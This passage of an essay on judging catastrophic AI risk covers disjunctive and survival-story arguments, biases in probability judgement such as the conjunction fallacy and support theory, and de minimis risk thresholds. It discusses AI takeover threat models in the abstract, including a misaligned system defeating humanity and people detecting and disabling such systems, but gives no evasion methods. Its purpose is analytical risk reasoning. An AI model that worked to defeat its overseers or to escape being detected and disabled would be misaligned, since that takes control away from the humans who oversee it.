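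### Soares and the many ways to fail

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, often heard that catastrophe would require a long series of unlucky steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he replied that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. He put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, at more than 90% within his readers' lifetimes.

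His argument lists things that have to go right. The state of the world must leave at least one careful organisation enough time to build a safe system and use it well. Researchers must work out how to make the system safe, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough. The organisation that first develops the technology must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology. If survival requires all of these, a failure in any one of them is a separate path to ruin.

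Suppose survival has ten requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met (these numbers are illustrative, not Soares's). If the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance of ruin even though each individual failure has only a 20% chance. But if the same underlying factor decides all ten, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of ruin is only 20%.

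Soares raised this problem himself. He accepted that the items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of the separate chances. He also accepted that, however many problems he listed, the chance of survival was at least the chance that he was wrong about that competence. For example, if there is a 30% chance that humanity will be competent enough to meet every requirement, the risk of ruin is at most 70%. Soares thought the real chance was small, and cited the US government's handling of COVID-19. His estimate therefore depends much more on this one pessimistic judgement than on the number of ways to fail.

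A commenter called titotal raised a different objection, that every item on Soares's list depends on the unstated premise that an early AI system with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. A reader who gives this premise a 30% chance can accept every item and still put the danger at no more than 30%, and adding more items would not raise that limit. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that human intelligence is so far from the limit that such a system would have an overwhelming advantage. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human play at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself.

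Disjunctive arguments can overstate a probability, just as chains of premises can understate one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that slightly overestimating each of many alternatives and adding them up makes the total far too high. If the 50 independent paths really have a 0.2% chance each, but someone who finds such a small number hard to judge writes down 2%, the total rises from about 10% to 64%. The post adds that people seldom do this sum explicitly and just remark that the case for some outcome is disjunctive, so the overestimate stays hidden. The criticism applies only where someone has overestimated the parts, so it is a reason to check the numbers, not to reject every argument of this form.

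### When survival needs the story

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the demand for a scenario around. They ask how humanity will survive, over a few thousand years, and discuss four answers:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
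- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

They deliberately don't discuss how the destruction would happen. They think critics are too quick to call a story of destruction speculative, when a story of survival may be just as speculative.

Destruction requires all four answers to fail, so it sits under an AND gate and the probabilities of failure multiply. Soares had reached the opposite structure, with survival under the AND gate, although he also thought the danger was large. Neither form decides the answer. Someone who gives each survival story a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 90% each, the figure is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. (The paper describes the gap between the last two as a 6,561-fold difference over the chance of *survival*. That is the ratio of their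 chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.)

Each layer's chance of failure should be estimated assuming that the earlier ones have failed, because the layers may share a weakness. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a castaway who might be rescued by either of two shipping companies. The castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. A storm that keeps the first boat in harbour would probably stop the second as well. Similarly, a fierce race between countries could prevent a ban on powerful AI and also leave little time for the careful monitoring meant to replace it.

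The authors conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Their calculation shows how confident an optimist has to be. If the chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful is at most 80%, then keeping the risk of destruction below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that the remaining two survival stories will work. This usefully makes an optimist's assumptions visible, but whether 75% is too high depends on the evidence about controlling AI.

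In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might hold each other in check even if humans could control none of them. Leaving out a survival story makes destruction look too likely, while leaving out a failure path makes it look too unlikely, so Dung treats estimates from survival stories as upper bounds on the probability of destruction and estimates from failure paths as lower bounds. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

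Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that they had overestimated by much. They compared their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for an unlisted reason, but probably won't. The comparison seems too generous, because people have been to enough parties to know why friends miss them, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI.

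The two kinds of estimate can also be used together only if they concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% is for permanent disempowerment by 2070. The four survival stories cover thousands of years, and their definition of destruction excludes AI taking political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The 5% and the 6.25% therefore estimate different events and don't form a narrow range for a single risk. Each is also a bound only if the probabilities behind it are right. A chain of premises with inflated probabilities can give a "lower bound" well above the true risk.

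## Do detailed scenarios lead people to misjudge risk?

The formulas for combining failure paths need probabilities. When a technology has no accident record, people have to estimate them by judgement, usually after imagining how things might go. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s and found that adding detail to a question often changes people's estimates, even when the detail shouldn't matter or should change them in the opposite direction.

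### A story that seems likelier than its ending

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

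The two averages contradict each other. Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the combination can't be more probable:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Students at the University of British Columbia gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

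Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are. A diplomatic break seems quite likely if Russia invades Poland, and this raises people's estimate for the whole story, even though the story also requires the invasion. Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, the figure was 50%.

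Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people just understand "probable" to mean something like "believable" by offering students a bet that didn't mention probability. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and a student would win $25 if their chosen sequence came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can't appear without the shorter sequence appearing too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

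The experimenters designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. The Istanbul experiment also can't show which group was further from the truth, because a scenario can exaggerate a danger but can also remind people of one they had missed. Mentioning an invasion may have made the 0.47% estimate too high, or the people who gave 0.14% may have overlooked a real way that a diplomatic break could happen. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year is too little evidence to choose between two estimates that are both below 1%.

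### What people miss in a fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) reports the opposite error. Participants saw a fault tree, a branching diagram of causes that engineers use, showing why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

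Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gave these results for one of the two shortened diagrams:

| Cause of the failure | Full diagram (93 people) | Shortened diagram (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown |
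| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change how cars break down, so people who saw one shortened diagram should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", bringing it to about 47%. They put it at 14% and gave most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system. With the other shortened diagram, which left out the battery, fuel and engine branches, "all other problems" should have reached 61%, but people gave it 23%.

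Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only a little better. Their "other" category should have risen to 44% but reached only about 22%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the shortened one, but the gap is large.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought starting failures *from all causes* were less likely. This added finding matters more for catastrophic risk because it means an incomplete list can make the total danger look smaller, in addition to giving the listed causes too much weight.

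People may neglect the missing branches because they fail to think of the other causes, because they are unsure which problems belong under which heading, or because they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports an experiment designed to separate these three explanations. Trusting the diagram is reasonable in many settings, since a mechanic's checklist, for example, usually covers the common faults. It is much less reasonable for a new technology, where the person drawing up the list may know little more than the reader.

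### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler put both errors into one account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If $H$ is one description and $A$ is the alternative, then

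$$\text{judged } P(H \text{ rather than } A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}$$

where $s$ stands for support. The main assumption is that unpacking a description, which means replacing a general phrase with a list of specific possibilities, tends to increase its support. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make them take familiar ones more seriously.

Suppose a reader gives the word "catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, and so puts the risk at 1 out of 10, or 10%. If three named failure paths raise the support for catastrophe to 3, the estimate becomes 3 out of 12, or 25%. If someone instead names several ways for things to go well, and this triples the support for "no catastrophe" to 27, the estimate drops to 1 out of 28, or less than 4%. In either case, the reader may not have learned anything new.

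Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by asking 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although the four options covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

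Larger discrepancies appeared when each doctor judged only one outcome. In Tel Aviv, 52 experienced physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each of them estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (14%).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives between one and ten years (55%).
- He lives more than ten years (69%).

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the average estimates add up to 164%. When medical students estimated either the chance that the same man would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. The estimates add up to too much when people judge one specific possibility against several unnamed alternatives.

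Such wording can also affect what people do. Medical students in Toronto all read the same facts about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When the notes also mentioned several more serious possibilities, 32% did.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock found the problem among professional forecasters too. In his project, which ran for almost twenty years, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Tetlock (2005) also had experts work through detailed scenarios for the different outcomes, and their probabilities then added up to more than one. Scenario exercises may open people's minds to more possibilities, as intended,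 but people who find each new possibility more believable don't necessarily reduce their belief in the old ones.

### When an example lowers the estimate

Support theory predicts that naming an example will raise an estimate or leave it unchanged. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that an unrepresentative example can lower it. In the study, 162 students read short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others judged the same possibility worded as "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

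Across all the descriptions, the plain version averaged 56%. Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference (57%), but naming an unlikely one, such as horses, lowered the average to 45%. Having students memorise a list containing "horses" beforehand had no effect, so the example had to be part of what they were judging.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggested that people sometimes average the support for the possibilities in a list instead of adding it. A weak example then lowers their overall estimate, even though another way for something to happen can never make it less likely. They thought this was more common when people judge by resemblance, as with Sarah and her pets, than when they judge by frequency.

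This result limits how far support theory applies to warnings. Adding up separate estimates for each part, as with the heart attack patient, can easily give too large a total. Mentioning an example within a single question affects estimates less reliably. People warned of "a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, or some other AI catastrophe" may give a lower estimate than people warned only of "an AI catastrophe". This is a guess, because the students weren't judging technological risks, but it fits how the professor in CNA's article reacted to the paperclips.

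### How the same exaggeration can mislead in both directions

Asking for scenarios can make a risk estimate too high or too low, depending largely on what the listener does with the answers. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, so the total risk is 10%. If a vivid description makes each way seem three times as likely as it is, a listener who hears one scenario and treats it as the whole risk will estimate 3%, while a listener who hears all ten and adds them up will estimate 30%.

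A listener who hears the paths one at a time will put each at 3% and may dismiss them all as unlikely. If the listener takes the probability of the most likely path as the total risk, the estimate is 3%, less than a third of the true figure. Adding up all ten estimates gives 30%, three times the true figure. If the speaker describes only four paths and the listener forgets the rest, the sum is 12%, which is nearly right only because leaving out six paths happens to offset the overestimate for the other four.

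Sceptics are right that each added detail makes a scenario less likely, but it does not change the aggregate risk. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability through scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

News coverage probably makes vivid dangers seem even more likely. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to compare causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more. Students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about twenty times as many. Slovic and colleagues reported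 that such judgements closely matched the number of deaths reported in two local newspapers, although they noted that newspapers may also follow their readers' interests. They believed that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence. They cited recombinant DNA, where leading researchers soon regretted raising the remote risks in public.

But a danger with no precedent can be hard to imagine. The geographer Robert Kates found that people who managed property on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on how much they could lose. A scenario of a larger flood might have frightened them and so brought their estimates closer to the truth.

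### The form of the question

Even without a scenario, the way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of a risk. Slovic and colleagues described an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor (1980) in which four groups estimated how deadly various illnesses are. The actual death rate for influenza was 1 per 100,000 people who caught it. One group estimated this rate directly, and their average was 393. A second group learned how many people had caught influenza and estimated how many of them had died, which worked out at 6 per 100,000. A third group estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, which converts to 26 deaths per 100,000. A fourth estimated the number of survivors from the number of deaths, which converts to 511.

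Four ways of asking for the same fact gave answers that differed by a factor of 85. Estimates of human extinction could be just as sensitive to wording, because they also require people to put numbers on very small chances, and there are no death records to expose the error. A survey that reports a 5% chance of extinction is therefore more informative if it also reports what people say when they answer in odds or estimate the chance of survival.

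### Making the errors smaller

Some simple changes to a question make people much less likely to rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When the question instead described 100 men and asked for numbers of men rather than percentages, the error rate was 25%. With both changes, it was 11%.

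This suggests asking people how many of 100 imagined futures contain any catastrophe before asking about particular causes. The result with the heart attack patient, where the estimates for "survive" and "die" added up to 99%, gives some reason to start with a plain two-way question. People can then estimate each path to catastrophe separately and compare the combined figure with their first answer. If someone starts at 5% and the paths combine to 30%, either the first answer left out some dangers or the later ones exaggerated them, and the person can check for both errors.

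Another common remedy is to make the probabilities add up to one. This works only for outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility, so failure paths that can happen together need a different question, such as which would happen *first*. The rule also doesn't remove the bias, because giving too much probability to some outcomes can be offset by giving too little to others. The Stanford doctors knew that their probabilities had to add up to 100%, but the short list still led them to give too little probability to the diagnoses it didn't name.

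An explicit entry for "all other causes" is better than nothing, but the car diagram had one and people still neglected it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A specific failure path should therefore be compared with other specific paths, not with a general category. How a category is divided also matters, because *Fault Trees* reported that a branch seemed more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Causes that nobody has thought of can't be listed, so their combined probability has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how often past accidents surprised experts.

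Telling people about these biases may not be enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues instructed participants to avoid the errors when estimating deaths, but the participants still couldn't correct them. Training in forecasting has worked better. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course of less than an hour in forecasting tournaments on world politics that ran for four years. The course improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what happened. However, the tournaments asked about events whose outcomes the organisers could check.

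## May a risk be ignored because its probability is below a threshold?

Anyone who estimates the probabilities of many failure paths will find that some are very small. A common way to handle these is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk is left out of the decision. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Someone who dismisses each catastrophe scenario as too unlikely to consider is using such a threshold, usually without saying what it is.

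### Why people want a threshold

People often ignore small risks. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of a cook deciding whether to drive to the shops for a missing ingredient. The cook might consider how long the trip will take and whether the shops are open, but probably not the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way. Nobody has enough attention to weigh every possible outcome of every errand. Regulators have a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Fiksel, a risk consultant who studied the question in the 1980s, wrote that they often had trouble interpreting their own statutes when a risk was chronic and low.

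If the threshold's only purpose is to save attention, it is a shortcut, and a good one if it usually leads to the same choice as a full calculation. Some philosophers want a threshold for a stronger reason, because they think the full calculation can lead to an absurd choice.

Their main example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In Smith's version, a stranger demands a passer-by's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if the passer-by refuses. The passer-by doesn't believe this but can't rule it out. If the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the strike would kill five billion people, keeping the wallet has an expected toll of five deaths, so anyone who goes strictly by expected value has to hand it over. If the probability is lower, the stranger can threaten something bad enough to make up the difference.

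*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) takes this further in a dialogue between Satan and Pascal. Satan offers to flip a coin every fifty years. Each time it lands on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next flip. If it ever lands on heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. (A googolplex has more digits than the visible universe has atoms.) The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million flips is one in a googolplex. The expected gain is therefore a thousand happy planets, so Pascal accepts. The inhabitants of every other planet Satan visits accept too, although they will almost certainly get only the pain.

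Monton (2019) concludes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake, because otherwise, in some situations, they will almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply that keeps classical decision theory and doesn't need a threshold. They model it on an old objection to Pascal's argument for betting on God, that some other god might punish the bet. Similarly, some equally unlikely stranger might do something terrible to people who give in to threats. This resembles Hansson's test for mere possibilities, which asks whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible. This reasoning works well if the two possibilities balance, but if one is even slightly more probable, enormous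 stakes multiply the difference, and the tiny probability may still decide the matter.

### How the rule works

Smith turns the idea of ignoring small risks into an exact procedure, which he calls de minimis expected utility theory. ("Utility" is a number for how good or bad an outcome is.) First choose a threshold $t$, slightly above zero. For each available action, list the possible outcomes and delete every one with a probability below $t$. Then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, use them to calculate the expected utility, and choose the action with the highest result. For an action $A$ with outcomes $O$, the formula is

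$$DEU(A) = \frac{\sum P(O \mid A)\,u(O)}{\sum P(O \mid A)}$$

where both sums cover only the outcomes with a probability of at least $t$.

With a threshold of one in a million, the passer-by leaves the nuclear strike out of the calculation and keeps the wallet. Smith says a person *may* do this. He leaves open whether someone could also reasonably count every outcome.

Proposed values of $t$ vary widely. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists some historical ones. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet reached 1 in 144,768 by a similar argument. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's figure, and thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person.

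Buffon's argument covers only one day. A man who faces the same chance of dying every day for a year has about a 3.6% chance of dying that year, which is high enough to justify writing a will.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) discuss attempts to replace the numerical threshold with a principle. One proposal is to ignore an artificial risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are well worth avoiding, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. Another proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could ever establish whether it had done any harm. They counter this with Hansson's example of several substances that each kill 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. If hardly anyone else dies of the disease a substance causes, investigators can tell who the victims were. If the disease already kills 100 in every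 1,000, the extra deaths cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation, even though the substance has killed just as many people.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

Even if everyone agrees on the threshold, a more serious problem remains. Smith imagines wanting to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses of that age and area has asbestos in the walls. Half of those contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, which is equally harmful. The chance of releasing blue asbestos dust is 1 in 20,000, and the chance for brown is the same. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, each of these risks falls below it, but the chance of releasing asbestos of either kind, 1 in 10,000, is above it.

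Let hanging a painting be worth 1, leaving the wall alone 0, and releasing asbestos dust −50,000. If the list of outcomes has separate entries for blue and brown asbestos, both fall below the threshold and the rule permits drilling. If the list has a single entry for asbestos, its probability is 1 in 10,000, so the rule counts it and may forbid drilling.

| How the outcomes are listed | Value of drilling with the threshold | Value of drilling by ordinary expected utility |
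|---|---|---|
| Blue and brown separately | 1 (drill) | about −4 (don't drill) |
| Asbestos of either kind | about −4 (don't drill) | about −4 (don't drill) |

This is the disjunction problem. Two outcomes can each fall below a threshold while "one or the other" lies above it, so the verdict depends on how someone happened to divide them. Ordinary expected utility is immune because splitting an outcome also splits its weight, and adding up the pieces restores it:

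$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}u + \frac{1}{20{,}000}u = \frac{1}{10{,}000}u$$

(If one kind of asbestos were worse than the other, the joint entry would need the average of the two utilities, weighted by their probabilities.)

Smith shows that insisting on the most detailed list of outcomes available makes the rule's problem worse. Drilling also releases plaster, wood or concrete dust, and someone who recorded its exact quantity and chemical composition could distinguish millions of outcomes, each with a probability below 1 in 15,000. The rule would then delete all of them, including the harmless ones. Both sums in the formula would be zero, leaving zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

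Another fix is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome on the list, so that at least one outcome always remains. But if someone divides the list into millions of roughly equally likely outcomes, none is much less likely than the others, so no outcome is ignored and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

People can divide the risk of a catastrophe by time as well as by cause. Kosonen mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years is 1 in 6, which no proposed threshold would exclude. But a century has about 877,000 hours, so if the risk is spread evenly, the chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour is about 1 in 5 million. That is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so they could ignore the risk in every hour of the century. Monton's threshold is much lower, but the risk in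 each interval falls below it too if the intervals are about nine millionths of a second. Kosonen says that ignoring a high total risk in this way "would be mad", but finds it hard to see how the simple rule can avoid it.

A risk can also be divided into failure paths that each fall below the threshold. Fifty mutually exclusive paths with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each add up to a total risk of 1 in 400, about the yearly chance of a reported fire in an American home. A sceptic with a threshold of 1 in 15,000 could ignore all fifty, but would have to take the same danger seriously if a critic described it as one path.

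Kosonen also describes a version called tail discounting, which handles this case better. It ranks all the outcomes of an action from best to worst and ignores only the extreme ends. The two kinds of asbestos are equally bad, so they are ranked together at the bad end. Their joint probability is 1 in 10,000, so a threshold of 1 in 15,000 can't remove them entirely. Tail discounting also wouldn't necessarily ignore human extinction, even if it were very unlikely, as long as better and worse outcomes both had high enough probabilities. Its drawback is that someone can offer its followers a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free.

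### A lottery with one bad ticket

Smith's other objection concerns a single outcome that seems impossible to ignore, however unlikely it is. Someone puts one bullet into one of a large number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With 2,501 six-shot revolvers, the chance of a death is 1 in 15,006, so a threshold of 1 in 15,000 would let the shooter ignore the possible death when deciding whether to fire. The same problem arises at lower thresholds if there are more revolvers.

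Most people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, but they wouldn't get the same painkillers by giving a stranger a ticket in a lottery where one of ten million tickets is deadly. Probability doesn't explain the difference, because the lottery would be safer than the average American car trip in 1978, which carried a risk of death of about one in 3.5 million. If the lottery also supplied the painkillers slightly more cheaply, Smith's threshold rule would require choosing it.

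Ordinary expected utility also favours the lottery, so the example isn't a problem only for thresholds. But the expected utility calculation at least includes the death, whereas the threshold rule ignores it.

In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a similar problem about belief, now known as the lottery paradox. Suppose it is reasonable to believe anything with a probability above 99.9%. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.99% chance of losing, so it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Kyburg's solution was to deny that someone who may accept each of several claims may also accept that they are all true.

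Someone who defends a de minimis threshold could similarly say that a person may ignore each small risk but not all of them at once. That seems right, but it means that whether a person may ignore a risk doesn't depend on its probability alone. It also depends on how many other risks they are already ignoring.

### Small risks and whole populations

Lundgren and Stefánsson develop this point into a dilemma. They first argue that any sensible threshold must depend on how many people bear the risk. A lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000 may look negligible in a population of 100, where it will probably kill nobody. But even a risk of one in a trillion does not look negligible in an imaginary population of $10^{20}$ people, where it would kill about 100 million.

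Suppose a rule allows people to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of death if no more than 1,000 people face it. A chemical carries that risk, and 5,000 towns, each with 1,000 people, decide separately whether to use it. The chance of even one death in each town is about 0.1%. Because each council considers only its own town, every council ignores the risk, even though the expected number of deaths across all five million people is five and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

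The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole population over time. A regulator deciding whether a new chemical is negligible would then have to consider its long-run effects along with those of chemicals that people will introduce later. This would take more effort than almost any other rule, although the threshold was supposed to save effort. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that nobody with ordinary limits on time and knowledge can do it.

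Regulators have long worried that many risks, each below a threshold, can add up to a large one. *Dealing with Uncertainty about Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, observes that if drinking water contains hundreds of chemicals, it is little comfort to know that none carries a cancer risk above one in ten million a year. In a country of 300 million people, one chemical at that level would cause 30 cancers a year, and 500 of them would cause 15,000. According to the chapter, this is less of a concern for a single substance that reaches people through air, water and food, because one or two routes usually dominate.

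Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave the example of engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of many components in a nuclear reactor might have that chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 100 such components in each, the world would take the chance 10,000 times a day. After 100 days the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Parfit thought that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not if it could affect a very large number of people or if they will take it a very large number of times. (Nuclear engineers do drop some unlikely hazards from detailed analysis, a practice known as screening.)

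Thresholds can also lead people to neglect small chances of doing good. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. With a million systems and a 1 in 200,000 chance each, firing them all gives a 99% chance of saving the planet. But each operator's own launch will almost certainly make no difference. If launching has some small downside and every operator treats their chance of making a difference as zero, nobody fires.

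Some risk analysts still defend the principle. In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) argue that the debate has relied too much on probabilities and should also consider how much people know. They call the principle "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) quote this description in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, a short reply in which they clarify the original dilemma.

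The evidence behind a probability does matter. Someone may put the chance of heads at 50% after testing a coin thousands of times, or because all they know is that it has two heads or two tails. Their evidence is much better in the first case. It makes sense to be more reluctant to ignore a small probability that comes from a guess. But Lundgren and Stefánsson had already pointed out that if the threshold varies with the quality of the evidence, the same dilemma arises at each level of quality. For example, the town councils could have excellent evidence about the chemical and still ignore the five deaths.

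### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith's solution is to decide which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they would be, instead of how probable they are. An outcome is more abnormal the more special explanation it would need if it happened. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes much longer, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If a poker player with three of a kind loses to a better hand, that is bad luck and needs no special explanation. Smith calls risk in this sense normic risk. His revised rule is to ignore outcomes that would be too abnormal and weigh the rest by their ordinary probabilities.

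This rule handles the death lottery well. A death on the way to the pharmacy would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but drawing the marked ticket would not, because some ticket has to be drawn and that one is as normal as any other. So the rule never allows anyone to ignore the marked ticket, even if there are a billion blank ones.

It also limits the damage from splitting. Let $ab(X)$ be the degree of abnormality of $X$, with 0 for something perfectly normal and higher numbers for things that need more explanation. To explain how "X or Y" came about, it is enough to explain one of them, so

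$$ab(X \text{ or } Y) = \min\{ab(X),\, ab(Y)\}$$

"Asbestos of either kind" is therefore exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal kind. If asbestos in general is normal enough to count, at least one kind must be too, so nobody can make the whole danger disappear by splitting it. Splitting can still change the result if one kind is too abnormal to count, but Smith proves that the result stops changing once the list is detailed enough.

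The same formula causes trouble when many unlikely failures add up. Smith describes an earthquake-damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and collapses if any one fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so each failure would be abnormal. By the formula, a collapse is at least as abnormal as the least abnormal of those failures, so someone deciding whether to move in may be allowed to ignore it. But if each support independently has a 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Smith leaves this problem open. He notes that one could choose a stricter threshold for such cases, though this looks ad hoc. He adds that a probability threshold does no better, because one can divide the collapse into possibilities as improbable as one likes.

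A technology with many separate, well-guarded failure paths looks a lot like this roof, so abnormality seems to be the wrong test for it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, raised three objections to the normic de minimis rule. In one, two paints for a playground are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the rule ignores that possibility, the paints count as equally good, although the safer paint is never worse and sometimes better. The same objection applies to probability thresholds.

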